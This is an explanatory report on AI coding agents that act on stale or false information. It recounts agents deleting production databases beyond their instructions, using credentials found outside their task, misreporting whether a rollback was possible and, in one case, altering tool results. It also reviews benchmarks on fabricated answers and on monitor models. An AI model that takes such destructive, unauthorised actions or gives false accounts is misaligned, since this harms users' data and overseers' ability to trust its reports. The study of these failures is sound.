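On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

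To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request that deleted the volume holding the production data, which Crane says took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier, or read Railway's documentation on the subject. The only evidence that the agent made this guess is its later explanation, though that explanation fits the rest of the account.

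Neither the agent's written instructions nor Railway stopped the agent. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the deletion took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the agent's request went to an older interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

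Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, largely because some reflect what was known early on. Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when his newest usable backup was three months old and his customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs describes the loss of those three months of data as permanent, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover recent data.

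On 27 April, however, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces his message and describes the data as restored, "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, since Crane did not say in his message how much data came back.

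Public records of the incident also differ. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, mentions that Railway helped recover data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. A researcher who relied on that summary alone would overstate the loss.

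Crane had good reason to believe that the backups were gone. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and according to Abdelwahab, the backups looked unavailable on screen after the deletion. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Like Grigorev, Crane had to rely on a display that did not show what the hosting company could still recover.

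### Gemini CLI: files moved into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder he was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. According to Vanlightly's reconstruction in *Remediation*, the agent's command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. It moved the files one by one, listed the old folder, found no files and declared that stage of the job complete.

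If the destination folder does not exist, a move command may rename the file to the folder's intended name. When several files are moved this way in turn, each overwrites the one before it. This fits the AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1178*, which reports that the moves overwrote all but one file.

The agent checked that the old folder was empty, but it would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another, so the check could not detect this failure. In the terms used earlier for health signals, the result had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the agent's belief about which had happened. Listing the new folder before the first move would have shown that the folder did not exist.

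It is less clear why the agent thought the folder existed. Vanlightly describes a failed command that the agent took for a success. The agent suggested in its apology that the command "likely failed silently". If an error message reached the model's context, the model mishandled it; otherwise, the fault lay in the command or the harness. One user in a Hacker News discussion of the case, reproduced by frontpage, said that coding tools sometimes fail to report to the model whether a command has failed, or cut the command's output so short that it is useless.

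Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, and it could not. Vanlightly argues that such an agent may be unfit to repair the damage, because it will plan the repair from the same wrong picture that caused the damage. He compares this to a case from a few days earlier, when an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's production database, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data, which would have stayed deleted if he had believed the agent.

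### Claude Opus 5: a live database in place of a scratch one

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026. The developer complained on Reddit that this happened within ten minutes of trying the tool, and that weaker models had never done it. Antipov (2026), a Russian security journalist, describes the technical steps in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

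The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. Prisma's "migrate diff" command compares two versions of that structure. It can do this using a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and then rebuilds from the project's saved record of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

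Prisma emptied all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, as well as its users and reviews. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from the project's saved record, which was out of date. The record did not include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those tables disappeared entirely.

Antipov's headline attributes the accident to the agent confusing the live environment with a test one. The command would also make sense if the agent had correctly identified the database as live but had not predicted that Prisma would empty it. Checking the database again would not have corrected that mistake about the command's effect. The name "diff" suggests a harmless comparison, though Prisma's documentation describes the shadow database as disposable.

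Nothing blocked the command, but the agent noticed the damage within minutes. It stopped, checked and told the developer what had happened. Backups and other sources held most of the content, and the developer recovered or rebuilt it.

### Who or what is to blame

Grigorev writes that the incident was his own fault. He says he had let the agent run commands he should have reviewed, had never fully tested his backups, and had made the database too easy to delete. Agents on his projects no longer execute Terraform commands. They can prepare a plan, which he reads before running anything himself.

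Crane puts most of the blame on the companies around the model. He says he used the most capable model available and gave it explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. He faults Cursor for advertising protections that did not work. As evidence of a pattern, he cites a bug that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite being told to run nothing.

He calls Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected all its customers. He mainly argues that written instructions only advise a model, and that enforcement has to come from the systems that carry out its requests. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, tokens to work only for their intended purpose, and backups to be stored away from the original data. He leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

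Railway accepts part of this. Abdelwahab disputes the claim that every token has full powers, since Railway offers narrower ones, but he concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. He also says that the interface worked as designed, accepting an authorised request from an agent just as it would from a script. Railway's chief executive had replied to Crane that such a deletion should not have been possible, so he too apparently had an inaccurate picture of the system.

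Critics also blame the customer. Readers of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes or run it near production. Crane can fairly answer that he did not know he had given the agent permission to delete volumes. But PocketOS kept a token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

Others blame the model. The developer in the Opus 5 case pointed out that weaker models had never wiped his database, but his report doesn't show that those models had the same access or did the same job. Gupta drew a similar conclusion from his accident and said he was ready to pay for Claude instead of using Gemini. Other users in the Hacker News discussion responded with their own stories about Claude. One had asked it to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole file.

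Nolan reports that Amazon's internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed this reference before a meeting about the incidents. Nolan also cites a *Financial Times* report that an AWS outage in December followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error".

The PocketOS database would probably have survived if the agent had asked before deleting it, if the token had carried narrower permissions, or if the deletion had been delayed. Each side can therefore name a real cause, and most name one that was someone else's responsibility. Crane had consulted lawyers by the time he wrote his account, and Railway promoted its own tools for agents in the post that explained the accident. Grigorev had less to gain from his account, since he criticised himself.

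The causes also call for different remedies. A 48-hour delay would have protected the data, but the agent would still have been wrong about what it was deleting and might have gone on to the next step. A better model might have checked first, but some checks would still fail or come too late, as happened with ordinary software in the AWS case.

Even when blame is settled, a customer may not recover much money. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

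### What a handful of cases can't measure

None of these reports gives an accident rate, because nobody has published how many times agents did similar work without an accident. If 20 destructive mistakes became public in a year, the known rate would be one in 50,000 for a million sessions with access to live systems, but one in 50 million for a billion sessions. Without the total, it is also impossible to compare agents' accident rate with that of human engineers, who sometimes delete production databases too.

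The reported cases are also unrepresentative. A nine-second deletion followed by a written confession makes a good story, and Crane invited reporters to contact him. Hacker News users described smaller losses that they could reverse at once because they had saved their work in version control, but few people would write an article about those. No one reports the times when an agent guessed and happened to be right.

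Selection also affects which kinds of error become public. If an agent empties a database, the owner finds out within minutes, but if it uses last month's price in one invoice, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Case reports therefore probably over-represent sudden destruction and under-represent small errors that persist.

Several reports of the same event may add little evidence. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Opus 5 case. One dates it to early August, although the database gives 28 July and Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. If later articles all draw on the developer's post, their agreement does not confirm what happened. Each accident also happened only once, and without repeated runs, nobody can say whether the same model would usually make the same mistake or whether different information would have prevented it.

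### Why a confession is weak evidence

The reply that Crane calls a confession, and treats as his agent's testimony about itself, is text the model generates from the earlier conversation and the new question. The model does not use a stored record of the computation that produced the original action.

Some parts of such an answer can still be checked. The agent said that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of its tool calls would show whether that was true. Crane found that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and those of his own project. But no log could confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging. It may never have distinguished between the two environments, and may have composed the guess afterwards as an explanation.

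The agent also seems to have confessed to too much. The one safety rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The deletion plainly violated the spirit of that rule, but the evidence the agent gives does not support its claim to have broken every principle it was given. A model questioned angrily after a disaster may produce an apology that fits the accusation.

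Users in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about whether asking a model "why" is useful. One argued that the model can only imitate a human's explanation. Another replied that it can at least read a long history quickly and point out where things went wrong, which may help the user find a bug in the harness. A third suggested testing this by writing a false history and asking the model why it acted that way. By that user's account, the model will produce reasons for things it never did. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with how the model receives the question. Gemini's statement that its command had "likely failed silently" may have been a useful reading of the history, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a memory.

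A log of what the agent did is better evidence, provided the agent can't change it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Hua and colleagues therefore have the harness record each tool call and its reported result, and sign the record so that the user can detect later changes. On three sets of test tasks, their system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness also recorded permissions and other security details in a structured form.

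Even a perfect log of this kind would not fully answer the question. If a tool fails but reports success, the log will contain the false report. The log can also show that an agent did not check a fact before acting, but not what the agent assumed about that fact. AWS's engineers could find the one-time check in the Enactor's design and see exactly why it had let the old plan through, but a language-model agent's transcript contains no equivalent line to inspect.

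## Controlled tests with out-of-date observations and memories

The accidents above each happened only once, but an experimenter can test the same model twice and change only one thing, such as how much time has passed or whether an old record is present. If the answers consistently differ, that change caused the difference. These tests can't show how often agents encounter stale facts in ordinary use, because the experimenter decides which facts change and when.

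### Deciding whether to look again

When a user asks about something that a tool reported earlier, an agent can answer from the old result or call the tool again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares this choice with what people would want. Its data set, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from slow-changing ones such as an airline's baggage rules to fast-changing ones such as a live auction. The researchers wrote example conversations by hand, and GPT-4o generated many more like them. Each ends with a question that the earlier tool result would answer if it still holds. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed unsuitable conversations, leaving 1,864.

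The researchers timestamped every message and made three versions of each conversation that differed only in the length of the pause before the last question. The pauses averaged three minutes, three days and three months in slow scenarios, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast ones.

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions on a four-point scale from "answer directly" to "call the tool". The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly favoured one side and dropped the other 46%. (They count 1,112 versions where people wanted a tool call and 1,904 where they did not. But their description of the cut-offs reverses the scale, so those two counts may be the wrong way round.)

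The standard is therefore people's preference, and the conversations were not connected to a real auction or airline that could show whether a fact had changed. The judges had no figures for the rate of change, the cost of a check or the loss from an error, all of which the earlier decay formula requires. They saw the three pauses side by side, and the researchers discarded all of a judge's answers if they repeatedly favoured a tool call after a short pause but not after a longer one. These two choices make the judgements more consistent, but they also encourage judges to decide mainly by the length of the pause.

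A model's score is the average of how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it did not call one when they didn't want it to. A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, the same as guessing would, because it gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Much of that failure is unavoidable, because the three versions of a conversation are identical without them, so a model cannot tell whether three seconds or three hours have passed. The results with timestamps are more informative. No model scored above 65%, even though the researchers had already removed the cases on which people disagreed.

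Some models called tools too often and others too rarely. Without timestamps, two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, called a tool almost every time, while OpenAI's and Qwen's models mostly reused the old result. Adding timestamps led most models to call tools more often, even when people thought a call was unnecessary. So they became more cautious in general, but only slightly better at telling which results were out of date.

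Difficulty with subtracting dates doesn't explain this. When Cheng and colleagues also stated the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and the rest gained at most four points. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests that they rarely considered time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts cited a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. Models also called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even when the pauses were similarly long, so they may have been using the number of turns as a rough sign of elapsed time.

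A general reminder that the environment may change had almost no effect. A longer instruction with example rules considerably helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others.

Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly on the test scenarios, so they had learned more than which training topics need a fresh check. But the same process had produced the conversations and pauses in both the training and test scenarios. It remains open whether such training would help an agent in the middle of a long task, or one that relies on facts that change faster or slower than ordinary experience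 would suggest. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Knowing the date without using it

In TicToc, a model that ignores the time may not have noticed it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noticing the time from using it. In one of its cases, a user talks to an assistant on 1 March about a health check booked for 6 May at 9 a.m. The assistant stores the booking, some notes on how to prepare, and the user's plan to rest that night and try again the next day. The user returns later and asks how to arrange the evening, given what the assistant has stored.

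The two tests differ only in the date the user returns. On 5 May, the assistant should help them prepare for the appointment. By 5 June, that advice is useless because the appointment has passed. The booking record is still accurate about what was scheduled, but it doesn't show whether the user attended.

The researchers collected 940 responses from five models accessed through a commercial service. In the basic version, the model could learn the date only by calling a clock tool. In other versions, they put the date in the user's message, placed a completed clock call in the history, or added a note that the scheduled date had passed. The table pools answers from 30 and 120 days after the appointment.

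| How the model could learn the date | Answers that treated the past appointment as upcoming |
|---|---|
| By calling a clock tool | 73 of 124 (59%) |
| From the user's message | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| From a clock call already in the history | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| From a note that the date had passed | 0 of 189 |

Four of the five models nearly always called the clock when they had no other source for the date, but 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock call still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock after the appointment date and was wrong in 25 of 26 answers.

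The models' reasoning makes the failure harder to explain. Of 346 answers from the four models that show their reasoning, 342 included a statement that the date had passed, yet in 116 of those the final answer still told the user to prepare. In the health-check case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that 6 May was a month ago, then advised the user to write down the appointment details, sleep early and try again tomorrow.

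Su and colleagues conclude that working out whether the date has passed is the main bottleneck, because supplying that fact eliminated the error. But in those 116 answers the model had already worked it out. The note may have helped because a statement in the input influences the answer more than the same statement in the model's own reasoning. The question may also have contributed to the error by asking the model to use earlier information, which included a ready-made plan for "tonight".

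When the history already contained a clock call, wrong answers rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after 120 days, so a longer absence did not make the mistake more obvious.

The note did not fix everything either. Of the 189 answers that followed the note, 102 used wording associated with having completed the event, though no one had recorded whether the user went. That count may be too high because it comes from a word search, which also catches cautious phrases. An agent that says "now that you've had your check-up" instead of "your appointment is coming up" no longer treats the appointment as upcoming, but it assumes without evidence that the user went.

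Language models scored the answers. Two of them agreed in 366 of 379 cases on whether an answer treated the event as upcoming, but no human panel checked their scores. All the cases were synthetic and in Chinese, and nearly all the evidence comes from one question.

### Remarks that overturn a fact without mentioning it

An agent can compare explicit dates, but people in conversation often reveal that their circumstances have changed without saying which earlier statements no longer hold. Chao and colleagues built STALE from 400 such cases. Each conversation history contains an old remark, a later remark implying that it is no longer true, and enough unrelated conversation to fill 50 sessions, or about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

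In half the cases, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user whose home is in Seattle later talks about arranging water and power for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns a different fact, and the agent has to infer how it affects the earlier one. In an example from the paper's instructions for writing test questions, a user says they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office, then later complains that a doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks.

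The example then gives three questions. The first asks directly whether the user still commutes by bike. A good answer recognises that they probably don't. The second asks for a scenic cycling route to work tomorrow because the user enjoys the ride. A good answer objects to the assumption that the user still cycles to work. The third asks for the best way to reach the office for a meeting tomorrow, without mentioning bikes or casts. The agent should suggest something like a taxi.

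The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first figure in each pair is for cases where both remarks concern the same fact, and the second is for cases where the agent must infer the consequence.

| System | Notices the change | Rejects the old assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
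| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The second question was by far the hardest for the models without added memory. Gemini-3.1-pro identified 92% of the changes to a single fact when asked about them directly, but when the question assumed the old fact was still true, it flagged the error only 30% of the time. This is worrying for agents that take instructions, because a user who has forgotten about a change will phrase requests as if the old fact still held. In the earlier archive-7 example, the engineer who asked for the deletion might well have called the volume "unused".

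The memory systems LightMem and CUPMem store selected information from past conversations and supply it to the model later. CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, checks each new remark for old facts it might affect and has a model mark each fact as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains in noticing changes and challenging false assumptions. It helped less with acting on the change, which Gemini-3.1-pro did better without added memory. CUPMem relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts a user may have, and it cost about $0.37 per case, against $0.02 for LightMem.

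Gemini-3.1-pro, the best of the plain models, also wrote the test questions, which may have given it an advantage. A smaller Gemini model graded the answers, though it agreed with people 95.8% of the time. On the third question, the grader was told to fail answers that were too vague, so some of those failures may reflect a generic answer instead of an outdated belief.

The inferences can be debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user has grown used to life in Portland and later reports finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The user is meant to have moved, but they could be on holiday. The researchers rejected cases that relied on loose associations, and an answer to the first question passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. Even so, a careful assistant might reasonably ask where the user lives now before changing its record.

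### When the old and new facts are both in view

An agent might give an outdated answer because its memory system failed to find the newer fact, or because the model had both facts and used the older one. A better search would help only in the first case.

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem failed. On questions that asked about the change directly or assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, its final answer was wrong for 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those that assumed the old fact. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark. It retrieved the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Most old facts therefore stayed in memory without being marked as out of date.

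Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested the model's part in the problem more directly. They used a public test made of numbered statements, where each statement replaces any lower-numbered one on the same subject. For instance, the history may first name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later name Thomas Kyd. Kyd is then the correct answer under the test's rules, even though Beaumarchais wrote the play.

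In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 100 questions using statements that a keyword search picked from a history of 455. The search found the newest relevant statement for every question, but the model's accuracy was only 45% with about four statements per question and dropped to 32% with about 34. The errors were mostly on the 74 questions that also had an outdated statement. On the other 26, the model's accuracy was 100% with about four statements and 88.5% with about 34.

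The 74 questions could have been harder in other ways, so that comparison does not prove that the outdated statement caused the errors. The second experiment removes this doubt by asking each of those questions twice. The researchers first gave the model four statements: the newest relevant one and three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. The instructions, which said that higher numbers replace lower ones, stayed the same.

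With the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. With the outdated statement, it answered 33 (44.6%) correctly. Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, dropped from 100% to 87.8%. Together, the models changed 50 correct answers to wrong ones, and every wrong answer was the outdated fact.

The outdated facts are often true in the real world and the newer ones are invented, so the model may have preferred Beaumarchais because of what it learned in training, regardless of the order of the statements. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing the order to separate the two explanations. The first condition narrows the question somewhat, because neither model ever answered "Beaumarchais" when the text mentioned only Kyd, which suggests that general knowledge alone was not enough to produce that answer.

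The experiment is a reason not to leave an old reading in an agent's context and add a correction further down, as harnesses often do to save money. The large difference between the two models suggests that stronger models may cope better, but two small models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

### Conclusions built on an outdated fact

Correcting an old fact may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. An assistant may have recorded its user's move from Sydney to San Francisco but still have notes about their Sydney commute and favourite restaurants there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that records which notes depend on which. As a precedent, they cite truth maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979 and which withdraw a conclusion when its justification fails.

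PACMI gives each note one of four labels. "Active" notes can support current decisions. When a fact changes, PACMI labels the note that recorded it "superseded", claims that relied on it "needs verification", and decisions that used those claims "historical only". For questions about the present, the system ranks active notes highest, then those that need verification, then historical ones, and superseded notes last. The original text stays in memory, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

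In the paper's example, an agent records that a hotel is available, draws a claim from this, and bases a decision on the claim. It then learns that the hotel is sold out for 10 January. PACMI marks the availability note as superseded, then follows the links to the claim and the decision and lowers their status too. A similar note with no link to the availability note stays active.

The test used 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one that assumed the outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the next-best system made 29. Almost all of the gap came from questions that assumed the outdated fact, as one would expect from STALE. PACMI has a separate step that compares each question with the superseded notes and warns the model about any false assumption. Without this step, errors on the 100 questions that assumed the outdated fact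 rose from 3 to 50.

Following the links to dependent notes made much less difference to the answers. When the researchers turned this feature off, total errors rose from 3 to 11. If the feature had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. The feature also had little chance to help, because each case had only six old notes and the model could see five entries at a time, so it saw the new fact in 98.7% of cases anyway. An agent with thousands of notes might benefit more.

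A system that follows links can also discard too much. Suppose the agent had already booked a room before the hotel sold out. The booking would still be valid, but a rule that downgrades every decision linked to "the hotel has rooms" would downgrade it too, and the agent might then book a second hotel. Such a rule may also downgrade a conclusion that still has other sound support.

Wang and colleagues report that PACMI never wrongly downgraded a note, but they explain that their cases could not reveal this mistake because every note that depended on the changed fact really was affected. The right labels therefore followed directly from the links, which the researchers supplied. A working agent would have to infer the links from text, and a wrong link could lead it to downgrade notes unrelated to the change.

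The opposite approach, overwriting old notes, clearly hurt accuracy on questions about the past. One comparison system, which had a model rewrite each affected note with the new fact, answered only 42% of these questions correctly because it no longer had the old value. An agent may also need the old value to undo a change.

### Environments that change while the agent thinks

In the tests described so far, the environment did not change while the model composed its answer. In Gaia2, a test built at Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a simulated clock keeps running during that time. If the model takes two minutes to choose its next step, two minutes pass in the simulation, and a message may arrive or a deadline may pass before the model acts.

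The agent uses a simulated phone with twelve apps for email, calendars, shopping, taxis and similar tasks. In one scenario, it must message each colleague the user is due to meet and ask who should order the taxi. If nobody replies within three minutes, it must order one itself. In another, it arranges to view a property with a friend, who may later reply suggesting a different time. People wrote 800 such scenarios, and the researchers adapted some of them to bring the total to 1,120.

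Before each call to the model, the harness adds waiting notifications to the model's context, so the agent does not have to discover every change itself. By default, these notifications cover the most important events. If an event happens after the model has started its answer, the model learns of it only at the next step, so long reasoning widens the gap between checking the state and acting on it.

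Software scores each run by comparing the agent's writes with a correct set and checking that they came in a valid order and, where timing matters, at the right time. It doesn't directly penalize reads, but each one uses up time. The software agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a set of 450 runs.

Froger and colleagues report that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, completing 42% of scenarios, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. They describe a general trade-off in which models with strong reasoning were often slower. The models were current in 2025, so 42% is a poor guide to what newer ones would score.

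An agent that fails a timed task by ordering the taxi after ten minutes may have believed that only three had passed, or may have known the time and been too slow. Its information was out of date only in the first case, but both failures get the same score. Telling them apart would require a record of what the agent knew when it acted, or a second run with the clock stopped while the model reasons. If the second run succeeded, the delay caused the failure, and a faster model might do better than one that reasons more carefully.

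## Controlled tests with tools that misreport what happened

A tool can also give an agent information that was never right, unlike the stale facts in the earlier tests. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a search service that filters its records by job seniority and company size. A search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 records when the request gave the range as "51,200", the format the service expects. With "51-200" it found 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter. With "vice_president" in place of "vp" it found none. Every response carried the standard web code for success and no error message.

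An agent that gets no records can't tell whether none exist or the service failed to recognise a word. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which measured such cases in 15 real services, defines a silent failure as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues that the failure should be attributed to the whole chain from the agent to the tool, including the wrapper code that connects them, rather than only to the service.

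### Faults that researchers inject

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents respond to faulty tool calls. The agents were given 30 tasks using real files, small databases, a local web server and a limited set of commands. In each run, the researchers' software interfered with one chosen tool call. Three of the nine kinds of fault (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) cleared up on half of all retries. The other six persisted: refused permission, a missing login, a missing item, a failed command, garbled output and a result with part of the data missing. The last two arrived as though the call had succeeded. Every task had another route to the right answer.

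The researchers compared each final answer with the correct one. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported a problem or gave no result. The table covers 525 runs per model.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
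| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task with working tools but report outcomes only for the runs with faults, so it is unclear how many of these wrong answers the models would have given anyway.

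One run shows how an agent can give a fabricated answer without inventing anything. The agent had to find the total revenue across all rows of a data set. When it requested the data, the researchers' software returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added up these rows and reported a total of 32,000.00, about a third below the true total of $48,750. Repeating the call would have returned shortened data again. The agent needed independent evidence of how many rows there should be, because half of a large table looks the same as the whole of a smaller one.

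Shortened results led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate of any fault for every model. The true effect is probably larger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the agent had asked for a single row, which the software could not shorten. If all the fabrications came from runs where data was missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

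When the system refused permission, agents found the right answer only 6.6% of the time but reported the failure honestly in 78.1% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, and their figures support this, though both effects are small. The fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model for about 4%. Garbled output led to fabrication about as often as refused permission did (16.4% against 15.3%), so the main danger is results that are incomplete but look normal.

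A more controlled comparison supports this. The researchers kept the task and the affected call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, in about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned an error stating that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the explicit error. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message helps only if the model acts on it.

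### Accepting bad data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for what happened in the revenue example: the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds an answer on it. They had considered another explanation, in which an agent retries a broken call many times, fills its context with confusing errors and finally makes something up. Their data do not fit that. Among the persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. (The gap is partly built in, because a shortened result never visibly fails, so all those runs fall into the low-retry group.)

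With garbled or shortened data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Some may have noticed the problem and sensibly switched to a different tool, so this does not prove that they accepted the data. Only 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Better evidence comes from runs in which the models had to act without first writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with shortened results. Writing out its reasoning apparently gives a model some chance to remark that a result looks incomplete.

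An instruction never to invent a value reduced the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It helped most when the tool had returned an explicit error. It didn't help when the tool had returned shortened results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats shortened results as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

Other experiments found larger effects from similar instructions. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut that rate to about a tenth. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, but only after a warning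 had marked the result as suspect. These instructions give an agent an acceptable way to report missing data but don't tell it that data is missing.

### A second model as a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agent. After an error appeared, this monitor reviewed each later step and could send advice, such as to stop retrying a refused call. Ordinary code checked whether the final answer's main values appeared in the tools' output, and recalculated any sum, count or average the task asked for from the rows the agent had retrieved. The monitor then checked only whether the answer addressed the right question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

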